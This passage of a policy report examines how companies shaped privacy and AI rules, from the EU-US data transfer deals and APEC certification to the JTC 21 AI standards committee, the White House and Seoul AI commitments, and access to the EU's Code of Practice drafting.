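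For the third deal, President Biden ordered American agencies to limit their surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court inside the Justice Department. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the deal. He sits on the board of the French data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). He argued that the review court was not independent and that the agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected all his claims on 3 September 2025.

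Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists the United States and Ireland as parties alongside the Commission. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that the court had still not ruled by 19 November 2026, when more than 3,700 organisations were using the deal.

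On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. This created a new problem for the EU-US data transfer deal, because the FTC enforces the companies' promises and EU treaties require independent oversight of data protection. The European Commission's decision approving the deal relies on the FTC 259 times, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. Schrems is the campaign group's honorary chair, and his lawyers are drafting another challenge. In July the EU's data protection authorities asked the European Commission to review the deal. American and European Commission officials reply that the FTC can still enforce the promises and that the ruling doesn't affect the safeguards against surveillance.

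The officials are right that the ruling does not change those safeguards, but a deal could fail on either ground. Latombe's case concerns the decision as the Commission made it in 2023, so a new challenge would probably test the point about the FTC better.

One persistent campaigner has damaged the companies' position on data transfers to the United States more than thousands of letters to members of Parliament did on the GDPR, though the damage was limited. The court can annul a deal, but the Commission and the American government write the next one, and noyb complains that the third is largely a copy of the first two. Between deals, companies kept sending data under standard contracts that the Commission had approved, which meant more legal work and uncertainty.

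### A certificate that few companies wanted

The United States preferred a voluntary approach. In 2011 the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 economies around the Pacific, endorsed a certification scheme called the Cross-Border Privacy Rules. Certification works as follows:

1. A company in a participating economy answers a long questionnaire about how it handles personal data.
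2. An approved "accountability agent", which in the United States is a private firm that the company pays, checks the answers against 50 requirements.
3. The company fixes any shortcomings and receives a certificate, which it has to renew every year.
4. The agent handles complaints, and a public regulator such as the FTC can act if the company breaks its promises.

An agent that depends on fees from the companies it certifies has a reason to be lenient. The first agent, TRUSTe, began certifying companies in 2013. A year later, the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised for its other privacy seals, and TRUSTe settled.

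After ten years, nine of APEC's 21 economies had joined its privacy certification scheme, but only a few dozen companies held certificates. The transatlantic deal also relies on companies' promises, but it attracted thousands because it gives them a legal way to receive European data. The APEC certificate added little, since most participating countries already allowed the transfers. The EU doesn't accept it, and when the Commission approved data transfers to Japan in 2019, it made sure that Japanese companies could not use the scheme to pass European data on to third countries. Voluntary privacy promises seem to attract companies mainly when a strict law makes them useful. Without such a law they may achieve little, as happened with Do Not Track, a browser signal that websites were free to ignore.

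Trade agreements gave the scheme more status than its membership justified. In Article 19.8 of the USMCA, the three governments recognise it as "a valid mechanism" for moving data across borders while protecting it. If Canada or Mexico restricted transfers and had to show that no milder measure would have worked, the other side could cite the scheme as a milder option that all three had already called valid. The article doesn't, however, oblige either country to let every certified company export data. The CPTPP also accommodates voluntary schemes. Its members must have a legal framework for protecting personal data, but a footnote lets a country meet this duty with laws that only enforce companies' own promises.

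In 2022 the United States and six partners set up a separate forum for the scheme, so that economies outside APEC could join.

### Privacy laws that companies helped to write

U.S. states began passing their own privacy laws when there was no general federal one. The clearest evidence of companies drafting these laws comes from Virginia, which passed its law in 2021. Reuters reported later that year that Amazon had drafted the bill and had greatly increased its political donations in the state beforehand.

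Virginia's law lets people see and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising. They can't sue a company that breaks the law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, after giving the company 30 days to fix the violation. In Washington State, Microsoft supported a broadly similar bill, which failed several years in a row, largely because lawmakers could not agree on whether people should be able to sue. More than a dozen other states then passed laws that resemble Virginia's. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, graded 14 state laws in early 2024, it gave none an A and almost half an F.

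This is stronger evidence that industry wrote the text than anything known about the treaty clauses. It is less clear whether the public lost. Virginians had no comparable rights before 2021, so the law gave them some rights they had lacked. The more likely harm is that a weak law reduces the pressure on lawmakers to pass a strong one, and that other states copy it because it is ready to use, much as Singapore copied American treaty text.

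In California, a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, collected enough signatures in 2018 to put a strict privacy law to a public vote. Legislators quickly passed a somewhat milder law in return for him withdrawing the proposal. Two years later, voters approved a second proposal from Mactaggart, which strengthened the law and created a privacy regulator. The threat of a public vote gave legislators a deadline that industry lobbying could not remove. This method required a rich sponsor, so it isn't open to everyone.

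### Keeping privacy out of trade agreements

Two European Commission departments disagreed over whether EU trade agreements should include a data flow clause. The trade department wanted one, and other governments and many European companies were asking for it. The justice department, which was responsible for the GDPR, feared that a trading partner could use such a clause to challenge European privacy law. They had not agreed when the EU concluded its trade talks with Japan in 2017, so the two sides in those talks only committed to reconsider data flows within three years.

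In early 2018 the Commission settled on model clauses for future trade agreements. One bans specific restrictions, such as requiring companies to use local computers or store data locally. Another declares data protection a fundamental right and lets each side adopt the safeguards "it deems appropriate", including rules on sending data abroad. Nothing else in the agreement may affect those safeguards. Unlike a CPTPP member, a government bound by these clauses decides for itself how much protection is necessary. The justice department seems to have won on the point that mattered most to it, while the trade department still got a ban on forced local storage.

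The EU has not always kept to this wording. Its agreement with Britain protects a country's privacy measures only if its law also provides general ways to transfer data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU institutions on privacy, warned that the agreement "creates legal uncertainty" (quoted in James, 2023, *EU Digital Trade Rules*, a report for the Left group in the European Parliament).

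The same argument came up over the digital trade agreement with Singapore in 2025. In *Digital Trade Agreements*, written for European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2025) called for the 2018 clauses "in their exact wording" and for data protection to be kept out of trade disputes altogether. The issue was more pressing with Singapore because the Commission has never declared the country's privacy protection adequate. The paper cites Singapore's weak privacy law and extensive state surveillance, and the risk that data will be passed on to countries with even fewer safeguards. The Supervisor shared some of these concerns.

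The GDPR still applies to companies that send Europeans' data to Singapore, so they need safeguards despite the agreement. Current EU law also offers several general ways to transfer data, so it would probably pass a test like the one in the British agreement. The objection is stronger for future laws. If the EU wanted to ban some transfers outright, a partner could argue that the ban broke the agreement. Trade officials might be the first to raise the problem, as they were with the AI Act.

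### The Digital Omnibus

The GDPR's text stayed almost unchanged until 19 November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws at once, including the AI Act. The Commission presented it as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. On privacy, three changes stood out:

- Coded data would no longer count as personal data for a company that had no realistic way of identifying the people in it.
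- Companies could rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI models on personal data, usually without asking for consent.
- Companies could more easily refuse people's requests to see their data if they considered the requests abusive.

The first proposal would have given companies much of what they had sought on pseudonymous data in 2013. But the Commission could also cite a September 2025 Court of Justice ruling that such data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. Critics replied that the proposal went further than the ruling.

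The Commission proposed the package without fully assessing its effects, according to a European Trade Union Institute study described in *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026). The study concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their data to defend their rights at work. Like the USITC's figure for the USMCA, the €5 billion estimate does not include the value of the protection the rules provide.

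On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on their position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplification. They rejected the new definition of personal data and proposed clearer rules on pseudonymisation instead (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). But they kept the plan to make AI training easier (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes the result as more AI training and less data protection.

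Neither side was happy. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained that the Council was backing away from simplification and had taken a step in completely the wrong direction. Schrems's group, noyb, called the training rules "digital expropriation" in its press release *AI*. The Council had been the companies' best route for lobbying when the EU wrote the GDPR, but this time it refused them the broadest change on offer.

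AI companies would clearly gain from the training rule, but that doesn't show that they brought it about. European governments were also worried about falling behind the United States and China, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness had criticised the GDPR as a burden on business. The Council still has to agree on a final text with Parliament, so for now the GDPR's rules on personal data and AI training are unchanged.

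## Who writes the technical standards for the internet and AI?

The GDPR requires "appropriate" security for personal data, and the AI Act requires companies to look for bias in the data behind high-risk systems. Neither law explains in detail how to do this, so companies turn to technical standards, which are documents that set out an agreed way to build, test or manage something. Private organisations write most of them, and company engineers do much of the drafting. This is rarely controversial for standards on things like screw threads, but standards for the web and AI can also determine what counts as tracking a person, or how much risk to people's rights is acceptable.

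### How a private document gains legal force

A standard starts out voluntary. A printer maker can ignore the A4 format without breaking any law, though its printers may sell poorly. The standard gains legal force when a treaty or statute refers to it.

Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments that regulate a product must base their rules on the relevant international standard, if one exists, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose. If a government follows the standard for a reason such as safety, other members must presume that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they can still try to prove that it is.

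In 2002, the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the European Union should have based its sardine-labelling law on an international food standard. The law allowed only one species of fish, *Sardina pilchardus*, to carry the name "sardines" on a tin. The standard let sellers use the name for related fish if they added a word such as "Pacific", and Peru, which caught one of those fish, had complained.

The agreement doesn't list the organisations whose standards count as international. European governments have usually taken these to be bodies that countries join through their national standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The United States argues that any body with an open, consensus-based process can qualify, which would include many American ones. Its recent trade agreements go further and generally require the partner to accept American goods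 that meet American or international standards, without demanding additional tests. All these rules cover goods, so they would apply to a hospital scanner that contains AI, but probably not to a hiring tool that an employer uses over the internet.

EU law gives standards force in a different way. Since 1985 the EU's product laws have mostly stated essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the process in a letter to the European Ombudsman in February 2026:

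1. The Commission asks one or more European standards bodies for a standard that covers particular legal requirements.
2. A committee of experts, whom national standards bodies appoint, writes a draft.
3. The national bodies collect comments from the public and vote.
4. The Commission checks the result against the law.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a product which follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

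A company can ignore the standard, but then it has to prove compliance some other way. Makers of biometric systems have another reason to follow it, because the AI Act lets them skip an outside audit only if they use harmonised standards or the Commission's equivalent. Most other high-risk systems need only a self-assessment, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*. For those systems, the standard may be the only detailed set of criteria anyone applies before sale.

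In 2016, in a dispute over crushed stone that had swollen under a Dublin youth centre, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must subject the drafting of harmonised standards to "detailed monitoring". In 2024, in a toy safety case, it ruled that these standards "form part of EU law" and that the public has a right to read them. Toys are typical of the products they used to cover. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell write in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that before the AI Act, the EU had never used harmonised standards to certify that a product respects fundamental rights.

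### Do Not Track

A standard that isn't backed by law depends on companies' willingness to follow it. The best-known test of that willingness took place at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's technical standards. Its members, many of them companies, pay fees, and its working groups try to reach consensus.

In 2007 American consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for a do-not-track list, like the national do-not-call list for sales calls. Engineers later found a simpler method, in which a browser attaches a short signal to every request it sends to a website. The FTC's staff endorsed the idea in December 2010, and Mozilla built the signal into Firefox a few months later.

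In September 2011 the W3C set up a working group of advertisers, browser makers, academics and privacy campaigners to decide what a website should do when it received a Do Not Track signal. This was harder than getting browsers to send the signal. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the main American advertising trade groups, promised at a White House event that its members would honour browser signals. Congress was considering several Do Not Track bills at the time, and the promise probably made them look less urgent.

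The group could not agree on what "tracking" meant. Privacy campaigners wanted companies to stop collecting data about a person's visits to unrelated websites, with narrow exceptions such as security. Advertisers wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research, and to stop only targeting ads with it. Suppose someone reads about epilepsy on a health site that contains an advertising network's code. Under the campaigners' definition, the network could not add the visit to a profile of that person, but under the advertisers' definition it could record the visit as long as it didn't use the record to choose which ads to show.

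The industry was also divided. Most proposals put heavier duties on outside networks than on the site a person chose to visit. Smaller advertising firms complained that this favoured Google and Facebook, which had enormous sites of their own.

In May 2012, Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers replied that such a signal no longer expressed a user's choice, and the Digital Advertising Alliance told its members that they could disregard it. An Adobe engineer who edited the draft standard changed Apache, the web server software, to ignore the signal from Microsoft's browser. His objection had some basis, since the group writing the standard had already agreed that the signal should reflect a deliberate preference. But advertisers would also have lost very little money if only a few determined people had switched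 the signal on.

In July 2013 the group's chairs refused to use the advertisers' proposal as the basis for the standard. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and prominent campaigner for a strict rule, resigned at the end of that month because he no longer saw a way to reach agreement. The Digital Advertising Alliance left in September, complaining that after two years the group had still not defined tracking. The remaining members eventually wrote a definition fairly close to what the campaigners had wanted, but by then they had lost the companies that would have had to follow it. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 and published its drafts as notes instead of standards because too few browsers and websites had adopted them.

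Advertisers did not need to capture the Do Not Track standard, because they could carry on as before if the talks failed. Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020, is technically similar, but California's privacy law requires businesses to treat its signal as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things.

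### Who sits on JTC 21?

A company that dislikes a harmonised standard gains less by leaving the negotiations, because the law behind the standard applies anyway, so it has good reason to stay and influence the text. For the AI Act, companies can do that in JTC 21, a committee that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC created in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two bodies for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate Code of Practice.

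CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the experts who write their standards, and their code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to identify these experts in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report that lists 143 people.

| Group | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
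| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The researchers found most of these people by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people others had described as members in posts, and a few from conference programmes and similar pages. Several insiders thought the list looked accurate, but the researchers could not confirm every membership. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the list probably misses at least a quarter of them.

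Corporate Europe Observatory seems optimistic in seeing no reason to think that some groups report their membership more readily than others. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a much stronger motive to mention the committee on LinkedIn than a civil servant does. The sample may therefore contain too many consultants, although nobody can tell by how much.

A March 2025 questionnaire from the committee's task group on inclusiveness gave a different result. According to the Commission, the answers show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had acknowledged that industry was still the majority. The consultants may explain much of the discrepancy. Counting them as independents lowers industry's share of the watchdog's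 sample from 55 to 38 percent. Whether that classification is fair depends on who pays them, which they don't have to disclose.

The largest technology companies make up a smaller part of the list than the report's subtitle, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards", suggests. More than half the company representatives worked for European firms, in fields such as medical devices and telecoms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, came from American corporations, and civil society had the same number. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four.

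### From membership to influence

A seat on the committee matters less than it seems because national delegations, not the experts, have the final vote. Each delegation has to follow a position agreed by a committee in its own country, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of these national committees. "I have seen people from seven different countries raising their hands," one expert told Corporate Europe Observatory, and said they turned out to have the same line manager. Trade unions and consumer groups with official status can speak and comment at the European level, but they can't vote.

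The few national committees that publish their membership look more corporate than the European one. Civil society had two of the 89 members in Britain, which still takes part in European standardisation, and about 4 percent of members in France. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation leader can't depart from the agreed national position, but one expert said the real influence lies in "how you say things", such as when to ask for clarification or how warmly to support a proposal.

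Many committee members do very little. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that twenty people follow the work and at most five do any writing. Five well-prepared people from any background could therefore have more influence than a hundred inactive members. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded group for small firms, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. Campaigners who take part told Corporate Europe Observatory that they make a difference.

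Money limits how much consumer groups and trade unions can take part in writing standards. The EU gives the consumer group ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, and those sums have to cover standards of every kind, from lifts to toys. One participant from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

The Irish standards body held the committee's February 2024 plenary at Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the Turin plenary that November. Critics found this inappropriate. But these arrangements are weak evidence of industry influence, because national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and the plenary after Dublin was held at a university in Bath.

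### Two disputes over the text

Evidence about particular drafts would be more informative than any count. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people involved in the work, who described two disputes in some detail. Both arose because JTC 21 builds partly on existing international standards. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that give priority to international standards where these meet European needs. More than a third of the standards in development at JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO and IEC texts. Of those ISO and IEC texts, seven had a named editor, and company employees had edited six of them.

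The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the global committee, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for this purpose. Many companies already planned to use it, so European adoption would have saved them work. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also the European committee's editor for quality management.

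The proposal failed. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, explained that the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, deals with an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act deals with products. The members agreed to go through the standard line by line, keeping what fitted and rewriting the rest. The Commission separately ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the AI Act. The committee wrote its own standard, EN 18286, but the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year.

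ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which covers gains as well as losses. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a bank's lending model may be treating women unfairly, the bank could weigh that possibility against the model's expected profit under ISO's definition, but not under the Act's. The expert on both committees said that nobody at the global level had challenged ISO's definition until it came up in connection with European law. The Commission agreed that the definition did not fit the Act.

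ISO's definition came from general business guidance older than the current AI industry, so technology companies did not invent it to weaken the AI Act. They benefited from the definition, and their representatives had no reason to question it. This is close to Kwak's account of cultural capture, but it doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that firms deliberately work to produce the change.

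In both disputes, the companies' preferred text lost in Europe. The same expert claimed that industry lobbying had kept many global standards as recommendations, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". If so, companies have had more success at ISO and IEC, where civil society is even less represented. But the claim comes from one anonymous participant, and no example of changed wording supports it.

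These disputes are also only the cases in which somebody objected. A company that offers its internal policy as a first draft may meet no resistance, particularly if the other members have no draft of their own. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that companies with a policy ready "can set the frame". LobbyPlag could expose GDPR amendments copied from lobby papers because Parliament published the amendments and somebody had leaked the papers. JTC 21 doesn't publish its working drafts or minutes, so outsiders can't make the same comparison.

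### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK). It wanted the Commission to disclose who the experts work for, make consultants name their clients, publish minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission had told the group that the Commission was "not responsible for the content they produce". When the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry, she wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that she found this hard to reconcile with the court rulings.

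In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission would also assess the finished standards itself, without the outside consultants it had often used for other laws.

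The European Commission refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude every company that makes AI systems. The Commission also argued that a draft has no legal effect and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

The reply also included an admission that the official list of experts shows which national body appointed each of them, but not who employs them. The Commission therefore had no reliable way to check whether a few companies dominated the committee, beyond a voluntary survey and what its observers noticed.

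In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to press CEN and CENELEC for more openness and made several suggestions.

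The decision is a fair defence of the Commission's conduct, but it doesn't show that the committee is balanced, because the Ombudsman can investigate only EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private. The decision also can't settle whether the public has a right to see the minutes and the list of participants. Anjinho noted in an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court of Justice had ruled only on finished standards.

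### Late standards and a shorter procedure

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025, well before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but most were not close to ready. In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that won the vote at the public comment stage could be published without the usual second vote.

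The shorter procedure makes a standard harder to stall. It also removes a chance to object to late changes and gives more power to the members of the small drafting group.

EN 18286, the quality management standard, came out in the summer of 2026. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, which made EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Companies that follow it are now presumed to comply with the rules on quality management. The other subjects in the Commission's request did not yet have a harmonised standard.

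By then the EU had postponed the rules themselves. Those for the main group of high-risk systems, including systems for hiring and education, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery apply from August 2028 (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Commission had cited the missing standards as a main reason for a postponement. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had slowed the committee on purpose, to keep the work at the global level. They offered no proof, and a committee that has to define fairness by consensus for the first time could easily be late anyway, but the delay still gave more time to companies that wanted it.

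### Expertise, and who should decide about rights

The Commission called industry's large share of the committee a "functional feature" of technical standards, and there are good reasons for this view. People who run AI systems know which records a system can keep without slowing down, how often an update changes its behaviour, and which tests seem sound but fail in use. Very few academics or officials have that experience. Companies are also the main users of the standards, which protect people only if engineers can apply them.

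This expertise helps with measuring a system, but much less with deciding what result is good enough. The AI Act requires the risk remaining after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable". An engineer can work out how much more often a hiring tool rejects qualified women than qualified men, but she can't work out from her knowledge of the tool what difference a society should accept. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that standards organisations seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

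Committees often avoid deciding which outcomes are acceptable by standardising the procedure instead. They may require a company to follow a series of steps to look for bias without saying how much bias is too much. Shrishak warned that a company could then "tick all the boxes" and still sell a system that does harm. Hallensleben acknowledged that this focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

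Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, have both taken part in drafting the AI standards and have proposed dividing the work. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the standards bodies would keep subjects that mainly concern making products work together or minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would take charge where people's interests conflict directly with a provider's, or where protecting those interests is politically controversial. After an open public process, it would issue "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as harmonised standards.

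The proposal would give contested choices to the Commission, which answers to Parliament and the courts and is subject to the EU's law on access to documents. Companies lobby the Commission too, but it would be easier to find out what they had asked for. The main difficulty is separating contested subjects from technical ones. A standard on accuracy sounds technical, but it can involve deciding whether a face recognition system may be less accurate for darker skin. Yeung and Shaw recognise that the criteria for dividing the work need more study. The Commission would also need many more specialists than the dozen or so officials who reviewed the drafts, and it might have to recruit them from the companies whose influence it was trying to limit.

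The AI Act, as passed in 2024, makes common specifications a fallback. Article 41 lets the Commission write them if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, including ones that fall short on fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable harmonised standard available or expected soon. The missed deadlines arguably gave the Commission grounds to act, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

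## Did companies shape the AI safety commitments and codes?

JTC 21's standards cover high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The EU's rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots are based partly on promises that companies made to governments, starting at the White House in July 2023. Companies helped to word those promises, and a company that helps to word its own promise can leave out whatever it would find hard to do, or keep the promise too vague for anyone to say it was broken.

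### Eight promises at the White House

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to have staff and outsiders probe new models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward people who report flaws, label AI-made sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

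Administration officials drew up the terms of the voluntary commitments in consultation with technology leaders, according to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, and the companies may already have been following most of them. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), records that the president and vice-president met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and that the White House later held a meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. Officials also consulted 20 other governments on the commitments. The vice-president met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July, but the fact sheet doesn't connect that meeting with the text. It also doesn't show which side proposed any particular wording.

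The scope of the commitments favored the companies. Promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023). This excluded every model then on the market, and a company that stayed just behind the leader could have kept releasing new models without the promises applying to them. For the companies that joined in September, the White House closed this gap by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best.

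Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) pointed out that the commitments fell far short of bills Congress was considering at the time and could become a reason to delay them. Advertisers had made their Do Not Track promise in similar circumstances in 2012. It's hard to tell whether the 2023 promises delayed legislation, because Congress rarely passes technology laws anyway. The administration called them a first step towards binding rules, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

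### Which promises can outsiders check?

WFDD's *White House and big tech companies release commitments managing AI* reported on the day of the release that the White House had no exact plan for making companies keep their commitments. That left outsiders to hold the companies accountable, and they can check some commitments much more easily than others.

| Promise | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
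| Reward people who report flaws | Whether a reward programme exists and covers AI systems |
| Publish reports on new models | Whether a report exists and covers the topics listed in the commitment |
| Have outside experts test models | Whether the company names any testers, but usually not how much time or access they had |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Very little without the company's help |
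| "Empower" trust and safety teams | Nothing definite, since the text sets no minimum |

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to score all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the question described.

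The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, scored at least 60 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

That last result probably reflects disclosure more than security. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and only the promise about public reports required companies to publish anything. Describing defences in detail might also help a thief. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so the promise made little sense for them, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

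High scores have a similar problem, because OpenAI might have done most of the same things without signing, and the method cannot rule out that possibility. Wang and colleagues recognise this and recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success and require a public progress report, for instance after six months.

### From Seoul to company frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments from 16 organisations, including Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats in condensed form the eight promises that seven American companies had agreed with the White House ten months earlier, and calls them "current best practices".

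The main addition was a promise to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, each company had to:

- set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable without further safeguards;
- explain how it would keep risks below them;
- describe what it would do if a model reached one.

In the extreme case, a company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all.

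This idea came largely from the industry, though METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had also promoted it. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul announcement. The governments then asked other developers to do what these three leading companies already did.

A framework is easier to check than a promise to "work toward" sharing information, because anyone can see whether a company published one on time. Several signatories missed the deadline. The company decides most of the content. It chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and can withhold sensitive commercial information. It can also change the framework if it publicly explains why. OpenAI used this freedom in April 2025, when it announced that it might adjust its requirements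 if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They are much lower than the White House scores because Wang and her co-authors checked companies against their own promises, and a company can fully keep a weak promise. Neither study could check what happens inside a company, although some developers have since let outside evaluators in.

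### Who had access to the EU's Code of Practice?

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the pledges because it explains how to comply with a law. The AI Act imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful, which it describes as having "systemic risk". Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. A company that refuses still has the same duties and must show compliance another way.

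In September 2024 the European Commission appointed thirteen outside experts to write the Code. Company employees had unusual access to these experts, though they did not draft the text themselves, as some company employees do at JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl investigated the process using leaked lobby papers and interviews with participants. Corporate Europe Observatory published the findings in April 2025 as *Coded for Privileged Access*.

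| Stage | Who took part | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Working groups and plenaries, from autumn 2024 | About 1,000 participants, from nearly 400 approved organisations | Comment in writing on each draft, and submit questions that others could vote up |
| Workshops for model makers | Developers only. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half the reported list | Talk directly to the experts who led the drafting |
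| Workshop for civil society, after the third draft of March 2025 | Campaign groups | Comment, after hearing that only minor changes were still possible |
| Final drafting, spring and summer 2025 | The experts, working in private | Leading US companies had separate meetings and saw the latest text |
| Approval | The Commission and the member states | Accept or reject the Code |

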